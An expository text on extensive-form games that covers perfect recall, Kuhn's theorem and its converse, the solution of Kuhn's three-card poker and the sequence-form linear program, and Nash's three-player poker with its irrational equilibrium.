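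A player can also lack perfect recall because she forgets something she once knew. Suppose she is dealt a red or black card and looks at it. She can stop or go on, and if she goes on, she must name the color after forgetting it. Although "go on" has the same name in both cases, she chose it at different information sets, one where she saw red and one where she saw black, so the two records at her last information set differ.

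Here, too, some mixed strategies have no equivalent behavior strategy. Suppose she tosses a coin to choose between two plans, "go on only with red, then name red" and "go on only with black, then name black". With each card she goes on half the time, and she never names the wrong color. No behavior strategy can do this, because she would have to name red for certain and also black for certain at the same information set.

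This example also shows that a player can learn from her own strategy. If she plans to go on only with red, she can infer that the card is red when she is asked for its color. A 1994 dissertation, *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games*, distinguishes two types of extra information that strategies can carry when perfect recall fails. Behavior and mixed strategies both carry the first type, but only mixed strategies carry the second. Adding either type to the information sets splits them until perfect recall holds.

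Perfect recall fails if a play can pass through the same information set twice, because the player's record is longer at the second visit than at the first.

### Other definitions of perfect recall

Game theorists have defined perfect recall in several ways. Kuhn's definition uses strategies. If one of a player's pure strategies allows play to reach some node of an information set, it must allow play to reach every node of that set. Selten's 1975 definition uses single actions. If one node of an information set comes after a certain action of the player's, all the others must too. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, compares only the sequences of the player's actions. This is enough because, in that work, actions at different information sets always have different names, so a list of actions also identifies the sets.

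In *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger were surprised that few people had checked whether these definitions agree. They proved that the definitions do agree, even in games that go on forever or offer infinitely many actions.

They also found a new test that doesn't use records. Each action at an information set has a set of ends still possible after it. A game has perfect recall exactly when any two such sets belonging to the same player either share no ends or one contains the other. For the forgetful player, choosing L at the first move leaves the ends LL and LR, and choosing L at the second leaves LL and RL. These sets share LL, but neither contains the other, so she doesn't have perfect recall. For the player who remembers, choosing *a* leaves the ends with payoffs 2 and −2, and both are among the four ends left by her earlier choice of L.

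The nodes of any tree have the same property, since for any two nodes, either the sets of ends below them are disjoint or one set contains the other. Perfect recall therefore means that each player's own choices are arranged like a tree, possibly with more than one root.

Kuhn's explanation of perfect recall in terms of memory is incomplete. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger cite a 1999 result of Ritzberger's that splits perfect recall into three independent properties: a player never forgets what she did, she never forgets what she knew, and her past, present and future are unambiguous. A player who answers questions A and B in random order, without learning which comes first, lacks the third property. When she answers B, question A is in her past on one branch and in her future on the other.

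### Kuhn's theorem

A mixed strategy and a behavior strategy can be outcome-equivalent, meaning that each end of the game has the same probability under both, whatever the other players do. The entrant's two ways of staying out in the market-entry game are equivalent in this sense.

*If a player has perfect recall, then each of her mixed strategies has an outcome-equivalent behavior strategy.*

The theorem applies to one player at a time, so it doesn't matter if her opponents are forgetful.

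We can see why Kuhn's theorem might be true in the version of matching pennies where the matcher sees the coin. Choosing between the plans HH and TT with equal probability is a different mixed strategy from choosing between HT and TH with equal probability, but under both she shows heads with probability 1/2 whichever side she sees. The two mixtures differ only in how they link her reply to heads with her reply to tails, and no play reaches both information sets. When one of her information sets comes after another, such a link can affect the outcome. But with perfect recall she remembers what she did at the earlier set, and can make her probabilities at the later set depend on it.

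For the proof, let σ be her mixed strategy. For any node n, let S(n) be the set of her pure strategies that choose the action leading toward n at each of her earlier information sets on the path. Let σ(S(n)) be the total probability of these strategies. The probability that play reaches n is σ(S(n)) times the probability that chance and the other players choose the actions that lead there. The second factor doesn't depend on her strategy, so we only need a behavior strategy that matches the first factor at every end.

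1. Whether a strategy leads toward n depends only on the record at n. With perfect recall, all nodes in an information set h have the same record, so S(n) is the same for all of them, and we can call it S(h). Let S(h, a) be the strategies in S(h) that choose the action a at h.

2. At each information set h, let her choose a with probability

 β(h, a) = σ(S(h, a)) / σ(S(h)).

This is the conditional probability that her plan chooses a at h, given that it leads toward h. Every plan in S(h) chooses exactly one action at h, so these probabilities add up to 1. If σ(S(h)) is zero, σ never leads to h, and we can use any probabilities there, such as equal ones.

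3. Take any end z. Let h₁, …, hₘ be her information sets on the path to z, and a₁, …, aₘ the actions the path takes there. The behavior strategy contributes the product

 σ(S(h₁, a₁)) / σ(S(h₁)) × σ(S(h₂, a₂)) / σ(S(h₂)) × … × σ(S(hₘ, aₘ)) / σ(S(hₘ)).

A plan leads toward h₂ exactly when it leads toward h₁ and chooses a₁ there, so S(h₂) = S(h₁, a₁). Each numerator therefore cancels the next denominator, leaving σ(S(hₘ, aₘ)) / σ(S(h₁)). The denominator is 1 because every plan leads toward her first information set. The numerator is σ(S(z)) because the plans that lead toward hₘ and choose aₘ there are the ones that lead toward z. So the product equals σ(S(z)).

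If one of the denominators is zero, then σ(S(z)) is zero too. The first zero denominator is also the numerator of the fraction before it, so that fraction is zero and the behavior strategy also gives z probability zero.

In the game with *u* and *d*, let the player put weight 0.3 on the plan (L, *a*), 0.2 on (L, *b*) and 0.5 on R. (Two plans start with R, but they are outcome-equivalent, so it doesn't matter how she divides the 0.5 between them.) At her first information set, the plans that choose L have total weight 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so she chooses L with probability 0.5. Only these plans lead toward her second information set, and *a* accounts for 0.3 of their 0.5, so she chooses *a* there with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The probability of L followed by *a* is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and that of L followed by *b* is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, as in the mixed strategy.

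In the forgetful player's game, which lacks perfect recall, a behavior strategy cannot reproduce every mixed strategy. The plans LL and LR lead to the left node of her second information set, and RL and RR lead to the right node. If she puts half her weight on LL and half on RR, the conditional probability of L is 1 at the left node and 0 at the right one. A behavior strategy must give L the same probability at both nodes. If that probability is the average, 1/2, each of the four ends has probability 1/4.

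Several mixed strategies can correspond to one behavior strategy, as in matching pennies. Thompson showed that outcome-equivalent behavior strategies can differ only at information sets that the player's own earlier choices rule out. With perfect recall, mixed and behavior strategies correspond one to one if we treat outcome-equivalent strategies as the same.

### The converse

Conversely, if every decision node offers at least two actions and every mixed strategy of every player has an outcome-equivalent behavior strategy, then the game has perfect recall.

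To prove this, suppose that a player lacks perfect recall but never meets an information set twice in one play. Then one of her information sets, h, contains two nodes, n and n′, and she takes an action c at an earlier information set g on the path to n but not on the path to n′. Let x be any action at h. One plan leads toward n and chooses something other than x at h. Another leads toward n′, chooses x at h, and chooses something other than c at g, so it never leads to n. Suppose she tosses a fair coin to choose between the two plans.

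Under the mixture, the player sometimes reaches n′ and chooses x there, so an equivalent behavior strategy must give x a positive probability at h. She also sometimes reaches n under the mixture, so she must sometimes reach it under the behavior strategy, and she will then sometimes choose x there. Under the mixture she never chooses x at n, so no behavior strategy is equivalent to it. In the forgetful player's game, n is on the left, n′ is on the right and x = R, and the two plans are LL and RR, which make up the mixture we started with.

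The requirement of two actions per node rules out cases like one where a player sees a card, can only press "continue", and then has to name the card's color after forgetting it. Her records differ, so she lacks perfect recall. But her only real choice is naming the color, so her mixed and behavior strategies are the same.

Most textbooks prove only that perfect recall is sufficient. Foo and Schipper give as examples Osborne and Rubinstein, Kuhn's own lecture notes, and the textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir. That textbook's chapter *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (2013) pairs the theorem with the conversion from behavior strategies to mixed ones. Readers can mistake this easier conversion for the converse of the theorem, because some authors, including Sakos, introduce it with the word "conversely".

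It is also not entirely clear who deserves credit for the converse. Foo and Schipper attribute it to Kuhn's 1953 paper, as does *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026). But Thompson, writing in January 1952, credited Kuhn only with showing that perfect recall is sufficient, and gave his own proof that it is necessary. It seems likely that both men proved it at about the same time.

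Thompson also defined a tree as solvable by behavior strategies if, whatever the payoffs at its ends, every group of players can guarantee itself as much with behavior strategies as with mixed ones. Perfect recall is sufficient for this but not necessary. For example, the forgetful player's tree is solvable if she plays alone, because she can always go straight to the best end. Thompson proved that a tree is solvable exactly when some tree with perfect recall gives every group the same guarantees.

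### Infinite games and unaware players

Kuhn's proof adds up probabilities over a finite list of plans. With infinitely many plans, even defining a mixed strategy is difficult. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, player 1 proposes how to split a sum of money, and player 2 accepts or rejects. If the proposal can be any number from 0 to 1, a pure strategy for player 2 specifies which numbers to accept. Some sets of numbers are so irregular that they have no probability in the usual theory of probability. If player 2 accepts exactly the proposals in such a set, and player 1 picks a proposal at random, the probability of an agreement is undefined.

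In 1964, Robert Aumann avoided this problem by having a player draw a random number and follow the plan assigned to its value, instead of defining probabilities over the set of all plans. Using this definition, he proved that perfect recall is sufficient in games with infinitely many moves, where the actions at each move can form a continuum. His result is weaker than Kuhn's because the behavior strategy has to match the mixed strategy only against a given strategy of the opponents. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger consider this acceptable for practical purposes. Schwarz proved the converse for infinite games in 1974, under some mild technical assumptions.

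Heymann and colleagues prove both directions of Kuhn's theorem for continuous actions without using a tree. In their model, a player has perfect recall if, at each decision, she knows everything she knew at her earlier decisions and what she chose there.

Foo and Schipper extend the theorem to players who are unaware of some of the moves. Someone who is unaware of a move cannot even wonder whether it has happened. Their model of such a game is a family of trees, in which the richest tree contains all the moves and the others leave some out. When play reaches a node in the richest tree, the mover's information set may lie in a poorer tree, which shows the game as she conceives it. In these games, perfect recall also requires that players never lose awareness of a move.

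Kuhn's theorem still holds in these games, but only if players never come to believe in a past that didn't happen. In one of Foo and Schipper's examples, player 2 chooses *a* or *b*, and if he chooses *b*, he then chooses *a′* or *b′*. Player 1 has a move, unknown to player 2, that takes player 2 straight to the second choice. There he concludes that he must have chosen *b*, although he hasn't chosen anything yet. Suppose he tosses a coin between the plans (*a*, *a′*) and (*b*, *b′*). In the game as he conceives it, he reaches the second choice only after *b*, and then always picks *b′*, so an equivalent behavior strategy must pick *b′* for certain. But after player 1's unforeseen move, the mixed strategy picks *a′* half the time.

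The converse fails even with this condition. In another example, a player is aware of only two of her four actions, L and R. The other two, M and *m*, both lead to an information set where she learns that they exist but not which one she took, so she lacks perfect recall. But she can't choose an action she is unaware of, so play never reaches that information set, and her mixed and behavior strategies are equivalent. Foo and Schipper recover the converse by requiring a player's awareness to stay the same along every path. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but the example shows that the weaker requirement that awareness never shrink is not enough. I think this failure of the converse is minor, since the player forgets only in a part of the game that play can't reach.

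### Equilibrium in behavior strategies

Kuhn's theorem and Nash's theorem together give the result that makes it possible to analyze large games one information set at a time.

*Every finite game with perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium in behavior strategies.*

By Nash's theorem, the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. By Kuhn's theorem, we can replace each player's mixed strategy with an outcome-equivalent behavior strategy. Replacing them one player at a time never changes the probability of reaching each end of the game, so all expected payoffs stay the same. The new strategies also form an equilibrium. If a player could gain by switching to another behavior strategy, she could also have gained in the original equilibrium by switching to an equivalent mixed strategy, which is impossible.

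The proof converts the equilibrium's mixed strategies into behavior strategies, then converts any deviation in behavior strategies into a mixed strategy to show that no player can gain from it.

We can check this in the game with *u* and *d*. Suppose he chooses *u* with probability 1/2. After L, she expects 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 2 = 0 from *a* and −1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 3 = 0 from *b*. R also gives her 0, so every plan is a best reply. Now suppose she plays L then *a* with probability 0.3, L then *b* with probability 0.2, and R with probability 0.5. Her expected payoff is 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0 if he chooses *u* and −0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 0 if he chooses *d*, so he can't gain by changing his strategy. These mixed strategies form an equilibrium. In behavior strategies, she chooses L with probability 0.5 and then *a* with probability 0.6, while he chooses *u* with probability 0.5.

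Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger warn that without perfect recall, a combination of strategies that looks like an equilibrium when players consider only behavior strategies may not be one, because a player could gain by switching to a mixed strategy. Such games may also have a mixed equilibrium with no counterpart in behavior strategies, and some finite ones have no equilibrium in behavior strategies at all, as the example of the forgetful penalty taker will show.

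A forgetful player also can't rely on improving her strategy one information set at a time. Suppose she plays alone and her payoff is 2 for LL, 1 for RR, and 0 for the other two ends. If she plans to choose R both times, changing either move alone lowers her payoff from 1 to 0, so each move is optimal given the other. Changing both would raise it to 2. If she could remember her first move, she would choose L after L and, working backward, would therefore start with L.

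## Kuhn's three-card poker: solving a game through its information sets

A player with perfect recall loses nothing by randomizing separately at each information set, so we can look for an equilibrium through the information sets without writing out the strategic-form table. The usual small example is the three-card poker game from Kuhn's 1950 paper, *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. Kuhn explained that real poker was too complex for a complete analysis but that the obstacle was computational, so he shrank the game until he could find every equilibrium by hand. He considered the limit of two players the only change that was more than a matter of size.

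### The rules and the tree

The deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts an ante of 1 into the pot and draws a card that the other cannot see. Player 1 then either bets 1 or checks, which means betting nothing.

- If he checks, player 2 can also check, and the higher card wins 1 from the other player. She can instead bet 1. He then either folds and loses his ante, or calls by matching her bet, and the higher card wins 2.
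- If he bets, player 2 either folds and loses her ante, or calls, and the higher card wins 2.

The game is zero-sum, so the tree below gives only player 1's payoffs. It shows what can happen when player 1 holds the queen and player 2 holds the jack.

```
                     Player 1 (queen)
                    /                \
               Check                  Bet
                /                        \
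        Player 2 (jack)             Player 2 (jack)
         /         \                  /         \
     Check          Bet            Fold         Call
      /               \             /              \
    +1         Player 1 (queen)   +1               +2
                 /        \
              Fold        Call
               /             \
             -1              +2
```

At the root of the full tree, chance picks one of six deals, each with probability 1/6. A copy of this drawing follows each deal, with the signs changed where the other player has the higher card. Each copy has four decision nodes and five ends, so the game has 24 decision nodes and 30 ends.

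Neither player sees the other's card, so every information set covers two possible deals. Each cell in the table is one information set and lists its two deals, with player 1's card first. The column gives the mover's own card.

| | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, first move | JQ, JK | QJ, QK | KJ, KQ |
| Player 1, after he checked and she bet | JQ, JK | QJ, QK | KJ, KQ |
| Player 2, after a check | QJ, KJ | JQ, KQ | JK, QK |
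| Player 2, after a bet | QJ, KJ | JQ, KQ | JK, QK |

Both players have perfect recall. Player 2 moves only once in any play, so the record of her own earlier moves is empty at all her nodes. Player 1's record is empty at his first move. If he holds the queen, checks and then faces a bet, his record is "first move with the queen, check" at both nodes of that information set. His records also match across the two nodes when he holds either of the other cards.

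Small rule changes would alter these sets. In one variation in *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024), player 1 can look at his card only if he checks. His first move would then have a single information set containing all six deals, though he would still have perfect recall.

### Sixty-four plans or six probabilities

Each player has six information sets with two actions each, and so 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Some of player 1's are outcome-equivalent, because if he bets with a card, he never has to answer a bet with it. He therefore has only three different plans per card: bet, check and then fold, or check and then call. This gives him 3³ = 27 distinct strategies. Player 2's 64 strategies are all different, because player 1 alone decides whether she faces a check or a bet. As Farina (2023) shows in *Introduction to Extensive-Form Games*, the reduced table has 27 rows and 64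 columns, and each cell is the average payoff over the six deals.

Player 2 needs 63 numbers to specify a mixed strategy but only six to specify a behavior strategy. This gap widens quickly as the deck grows. With 13 cards and the same rules, there are 13 × 12 = 156 deals, and the tree has 1,405 nodes. Player 1 now has 3¹³ plans, about 1.6 million, and player 2 has 4¹³, about 67 million, so the reduced table has about 107 trillion cells. The strategic form grows exponentially with the number of cards because a complete plan combines a choice for every card a player might hold, although she will hold only one.

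### How often to bluff and how often to call

Backward induction does not work here because the game has no subgame smaller than itself. When player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, she cannot tell whether player 1 has the jack or the king, so whether she should call depends on how often he bets with the jack.

Some choices are still easy. A player who faces a bet should call with the king and fold with the jack. Player 2 should bet with the king after a check, since she can't lose. Two more choices follow from these.

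- Player 1 should check with the queen. If he bets, a jack folds and a king calls, so he wins 1 or loses 2. If he checks and then calls, he also loses 2 to a king, but against a jack he wins 1, or 2 if she bluffs.
- Player 2 should check with the queen after a check. If she bets, a jack folds and a king calls, so she wins no more than by checking and may lose more.

Kuhn also checked that no equilibrium uses any of the discarded choices. Five probabilities are left. Player 1 bets with the jack with probability α, calls with the queen with probability β after he has checked and she has bet, and bets with the king with probability γ. Player 2 bets with the jack after a check with probability r, and calls a bet with the queen with probability s. In equilibrium,

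α = γ/3, β = 1/3 + γ/3, r = 1/3, s = 1/3,

where γ can be any number from 0 to 1. Player 1 thus has a whole family of equilibrium strategies, while player 2 has only one. The value of the game to player 1 is −1/18.

We can get these numbers from the indifference principle. For player 2's calling frequency s, suppose player 1 holds the jack. He loses 1 if he checks. If he bets, half the time she has the king and he loses 2. The other half she has the queen, and he loses 2 with probability s and wins 1 with probability 1 − s. He therefore expects

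1/2 × (−2) + 1/2 × (1 − 3s) = −1/2 − 3s/2,

which equals −1 when s = 1/3. If she called less often, he would always bluff with the jack, and if she called more often, he would never do so.

To relate player 1's bluffing frequency α to γ, suppose player 2 holds the queen and he bets. He is equally likely to have been dealt the jack or the king, so after the bet these hands have weights α and γ. Calling earns her a weighted total of 2α − 2γ, and folding earns her −α − γ. These are equal when γ = 3α, so one in four of his bets is a bluff. The same calculation for player 2's jack after a check and player 1's queen facing a bet gives the values of β and r.

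The probability γ is free because player 1 does equally well by betting or checking with the king. A bet earns him 1 extra if she has the queen and calls, and a check earns him 1 extra if she has the jack and bluffs. Each happens with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so he expects 7/6 either way.

The first player expects −1 with the jack. With the queen he checks, and because he is indifferent between calling and folding if the second player bets, we can suppose that he folds. He then loses 1 to a king. Against a jack he wins 1 two thirds of the time and loses 1 one third of the time, for an average of 1/3. His expected payoff with the queen is therefore 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 1/3 = −1/3. The average over the three cards is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = −1/18 per round. Kuhn thought it plausible that the first player loses on average because he has to act first.

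At one end of the family, with γ = 0, player 1 never makes the first bet. Player 2 must still plan to call with the queen one time in three. If she planned to call less often, he would gain by bluffing with the jack, and if more often, he would gain by betting with the king. As in the market-entry game, the equilibrium depends on a plan for a situation that never arises.

Kuhn first solved the game with mixed strategies, which gave a much messier result. He found 12 basic optimal strategies for player 1, and these and their mixtures form a five-dimensional set of optimal strategies. In behavior strategies this set reduces to the line above. Player 2 has two basic optimal strategies. In one she chooses with equal probability among three plans: bluff with the jack but don't call with the queen, call with the queen but don't bluff with the jack, and do neither. In the other she does both with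 probability 1/3 and neither with probability 2/3. Under either strategy, she bluffs with the jack one time in three and calls with the queen one time in three. Any correlation between the two choices doesn't matter, because she never holds both cards in one round.

The line arises because the bet equals the ante. Kuhn also solved the game with an ante of 1 and a bet of b. If b is less than 1, player 1 has a unique equilibrium strategy, in which he always bets with the king. If b is between 1 and 2, he never makes the first bet. The value to him is −b²/(6(2 + b)) in the first case and −b(2 − b)/(6(2 + b)) in the second. Both formulas give −1/18 at b = 1, his largest loss for any bet size. Once the bet reaches twice the ante, neither player gains by bluffing, and the value of the game is 0.

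### The sequence form

Larger games need a method that a computer can carry out. Linear programming, which maximizes a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, can solve a zero-sum game from its table, but the table may be enormous. Behavior strategies take fewer numbers to describe, but payoffs are not linear in them. For example, the probability that player 1 checks with the queen and then calls is the product of two of his own probabilities, and linear programming can't handle such products.

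The sequence form avoids both problems by using the product itself as the variable. The Russian mathematician I. V. Romanovskii published the idea in 1962, and Bernhard von Stengel, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo developed it independently in the 1990s. The method takes four steps.

**1. A variable for each sequence.** A sequence is a list of a player's own actions, in order, along some path through the tree. Player 1 has four sequences for each card ("bet", "check", "check, fold" and "check, call"), plus the empty sequence, in which he has not yet moved, for a total of 13. Player 2 also has 13, with two actions at each of six information sets plus the empty sequence. The weight of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Player 1's weights are written x(Q bet), x(Q check) and so on, where Q stands for the queen.

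**2. Constraints at each information set.** The empty sequence has weight 1, and no weight is negative. At each information set, the weights of the sequences that continue from it add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there. For player 1's queen,

x(Q bet) + x(Q check) = 1,

x(Q check, fold) + x(Q check, call) = x(Q check).

These equations are linear, and each player has six of them, plus one for the empty sequence. We recover a behavior strategy by taking ratios like those in Kuhn's theorem. For example, the probability of calling with the queen is x(Q check, call) / x(Q check).

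**3. Payoffs.** The expected payoff is a sum over the ends of the tree. Each term is the payoff at that end multiplied by the chance probability, one of player 1's weights and one of player 2's. If one player's weights are fixed, the expected payoff is linear in the other's.

**4. One linear program.** Player 1 wants the weights that guarantee him the most against an opponent who replies as well as she can. For each of player 2's information sets h, let v(h) be the amount that plays through h add to his expected payoff. She picks the action that leaves him less, so v(h) can't exceed what either action leaves him. If she has the queen and faces a bet, the two limits are

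v ≤ 1/6 × x(J bet) + 1/6 × x(K bet) if she folds,

v ≤ −2/6 × x(J bet) + 2/6 × x(K bet) if she calls.

Player 1 maximizes the sum of the six v's subject to these limits and to the constraints from step 2. In games where player 2 moves more than once, the limit for an action also includes the v's of her information sets that follow it. Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, derives the same program from duality, the principle that every linear program has a companion program with the same optimal value. Solving the companion program gives player 2's equilibrium strategy.

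We can test this on the equilibrium with γ = 0, in which player 1 always checks first and then calls with the queen one time in three. Player 2's three information sets after a bet add nothing to his payoff, because player 1 never bets. The other three contribute the following amounts.

| Player 2's card, after a check | If she checks | If she bets | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
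| Queen | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| King | −1/3 | −7/18 | −7/18 |

The v's add up to 1/3 + 0 − 7/18 = −1/18, the value of the game. The two entries for the jack are equal because she is indifferent about bluffing.

### Why the method needs perfect recall

The second step assumes that a single sequence leads to each information set, which is what perfect recall provides. The player who forgets whether she chose L or R reaches her second information set after L at one node and after R at the other, so no single weight belongs on the right-hand side of the equation. We could give her separate weights for LL, LR, RL and RR, but she must choose L with the same probability at both nodes. That requires the nonlinear equation x(LL)/x(L) = x(RL)/x(R).

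With perfect recall, the number of variables and constraints is at most proportional to the size of the tree. In the 13-card game, player 1's program has 52 weights and 26 v's, in place of a table with 107 trillion cells. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They can therefore solve any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of its tree, and Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm that does this. They also proved that without perfect recall it is NP-hard to determine whether a player can guarantee herself a given payoff, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Without perfect recall, her best behavior strategy may even require irrational probabilities.

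Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, cite a proof that finding a player's best pure strategy in a zero-sum game with chance moves is NP-hard, even with perfect recall. They show that without chance moves it takes only linear time. A chance move such as a deal of cards can therefore make the best pure strategy hard to find. Allowing players to randomize makes the problem easier, because the best behavior strategy can still be found in polynomial time.

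The sequence form is also useful in practice. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman compared it with the reduced table in computational experiments in *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, and only the sequence form was practical for larger games. Farina points out, though, that one learning algorithm, multiplicative weights, can still work on the table implicitly, with computation per step proportional to the size of the tree.

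The linear program guarantees the value of the game but not sensible play after an opponent's mistake. In *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, Miltersen and Sørensen added a single raise to Kuhn's game and solved it with standard software. In the solution, player 1 checks with the highest card, player 2 sometimes bluffs with the lowest, and player 1 then calls instead of raising. Player 1 could not lose anything by raising, but a sensible opponent would always fold, so the program treats calling and raising as equally good. The market-entry game showed the same weakness of Nash equilibrium, and the remedy is similar. Their *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (2007) requires every sequence of k actions to have a weight of at least εᵏ and then lets ε shrink to zero. The result is a sequential equilibrium, and for zero-sum games the computation still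 takes polynomial time.

Full-size poker is too large for these linear programs, which researchers have used on simplified versions of Texas hold'em with about ten million positions. Two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ positions according to Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, about 30 billion times as many. In 2015 researchers solved it almost exactly with a variant of counterfactual regret minimization, which plays the game against itself and shifts probability at each information set toward actions that would have done better. The no-limit game that computer programs have played in competition since 2010 has 6.31 × 10¹⁶⁴ positions, and Johanson calculated that the standard form of this method would need about 10¹⁶² bytes of memory to solve it. Programs therefore solve pieces of the no-limit game during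 play. According to Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, these pieces have tens of millions of positions and must be solved within a few seconds. Their program runs one round of the method in 0.4 milliseconds on a single graphics processor for a piece with 83,040 information sets. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reports 47 to 54 milliseconds per round on a desktop machine, which allows hundreds of rounds before each decision.

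## Nash's three-player poker: an equilibrium that exists but is hard to compute

Linear programming solves Kuhn's poker because the game has two players and their payoffs add up to zero. The method doesn't work with a third player, even if the payoffs still add up to zero, because one player's loss no longer equals another's gain. Nash closed his 1951 paper with a three-player poker game small enough to solve by hand. It has exactly one equilibrium, and its probabilities involve the square root of 321.

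### Fourteen unknowns

The deck is large, with equally many high and low cards, and each player gets one card. We can therefore treat the three cards as independent, each high with probability 1/2. Every player antes two chips, and they act in turn, starting with player 1. A player can pass or open by betting two chips. Once somebody opens, each of the others has one chance to call with two chips or fold. The players with the highest cards among those who bet then split the pot equally. If all three pass, they take back their antes.

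Suppose player 1 opens with a high card, player 2 calls with a high card, and player 3 folds. The pot holds 10 chips, so players 1 and 2 each get back 5 for the 4 they put in and gain 1. Player 3 loses 2.

Each player has eight information sets, four for each card. Player 1, for example, first decides whether to open. If he passes, he may later face a bet from player 3, a bet from player 2 that player 3 has called, or one that player 3 has not called. Even after we merge outcome-equivalent strategies, the strategic-form table has 81 × 100 × 256 cells, about two million. Nash avoided this table by working with "behavior parameters", his name for the probabilities in a behavior strategy. Two years later, Kuhn's theorem justified this change for all players with perfect recall.

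A player with a high card should always bet at her last opportunity, which settles 10 of the 24 information sets. Nash used a Greek letter for the probability of betting at each of the other 14, and showed that ten of these probabilities must be zero. Player 1 never opens with a low card, which removes one letter. Anyone who sees him open therefore knows that his card is high and folds a low one, which removes three more. The last six are calls with a low card. Nash ruled out each one by assuming that an equilibrium used it and deducing further conditions until they conflicted. The closest decision among the six comes when player 3 has opened, player 1 has folded, and player 2 holds a low card. In the equilibrium, she loses 2 chips by folding and an average of 2.06 by calling.

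Four probabilities remain.

| Player and card | Situation | Probability of opening |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, high | First to act | 0.308 |
| Player 2, high | Player 1 has passed | 0.826 |
| Player 2, low | Player 1 has passed | 0.044 |
| Player 3, low | Both others have passed | 0.635 |

Player 1 passes more than two thirds of his high cards because he can still call if someone behind him bluffs. Player 3 bluffs often because two passes make low cards more likely. After two passes, player 1's card is low with probability 0.591 and player 2's with probability 0.846, so both are low with probability 0.5. A bluff then wins 4 chips half the time and loses 4 otherwise, so player 3 is indifferent between bluffing and passing.

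Players 1, 2 and 3 expect about −0.147, −0.096 and 0.243 chips a round, so acting later is an advantage. Unlike the value of a two-player zero-sum game, these amounts are not guaranteed. Player 3 can count on 0.243 only if the other two also keep to their equilibrium strategies, and those two might do better by working together. Nash referred readers to a longer study of the game that examines such coalitions and varies the ratio of ante to bet.

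### Where the square root comes from

With each card, player 2 sometimes opens and sometimes passes, so she must be indifferent between opening and passing. The two indifference conditions, one for each card, determine the probability α that player 1 opens with a high card and the probability η that player 3 bluffs.

Player 1 always passes a low card and passes a high card with probability 1 − α. After he passes, his card is therefore low with probability w = 1/(2 − α).

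If player 2 holds a low card and opens, she wins 4 if both others have low cards and loses 4 otherwise, for an average of 4w − 4. If she passes, she loses her ante of 2 whenever player 3 opens, for an average of −(1 + η). Setting these equal gives

η(2 − α) = 2 − 3α.

If player 2 holds a high card and opens, she wins 4 when both others have low cards and 1 when exactly one does, for an average of 2w + 1/2. If she passes and calls any bet, she expects η(1 + 2w) from player 3's bluffs and w/2 from player 3's high cards. Setting these equal gives

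η(8 − 2α) = 5 − α.

Eliminating η leaves 5α² − 21α + 6 = 0. Its solutions are (21 ± √321)/10, or about 0.308 and 3.89, and only the smaller can be a probability. The other two probabilities in the table follow because player 1 must be indifferent with a high card and player 3 with a low one.

The payoffs in this game are whole numbers and the chance probabilities are rational, but every equilibrium includes at least one irrational probability. This is also true of equilibria in mixed strategies, because converting mixed strategies to behavior strategies takes only addition and division, which would keep rational probabilities rational.

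A two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. In any equilibrium, player 1 is indifferent among the pure strategies he uses, and this condition involves only player 2's probabilities. Likewise, player 2's indifference involves only player 1's probabilities. Once the set of strategies each player uses is fixed, the equilibrium conditions are therefore linear equations and inequalities with rational coefficients, and if such a system has a solution, it has a rational one. With three players, the conditions for player 2's indifference contain the product αη of the other two players' probabilities, which leads to a quadratic equation.

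The two-player argument also gives a way to find an equilibrium by guessing which pure strategies each player uses and solving the linear system. However, with 50 strategies per player there are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, pairs of guesses.

### Following a line to its end

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but its proof gives no efficient way to find one. In the proof of Sperner's lemma, we find a room with all three labels by walking from door to door. If we divide each side of the triangle into 2²⁰ parts, for an accuracy of about one in a million, the triangle has 2⁴⁰ rooms, over a trillion. The walk may pass through a large share of them.

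Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, states the abstract version of this search, called End-of-a-Line. The rooms are the 2ᵐ strings of m zeros and ones. We are given only two small circuits, S and P, which compute the next room and the previous room from any given one. Two rooms x and y are connected if S(x) = y and P(y) = x, so every room has at most one successor and one predecessor, and the rooms form lines and loops. The room 00…0 has no predecessor. The task is to find any other end of a line.

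With m = 2, suppose that S sends 00 to 10, 10 to 01, and 01 to itself, and that P reverses the first two steps. The line runs from 00 through 10 to its end at 01. With m = 100, following the line one step at a time could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, although the circuits might fit on a page.

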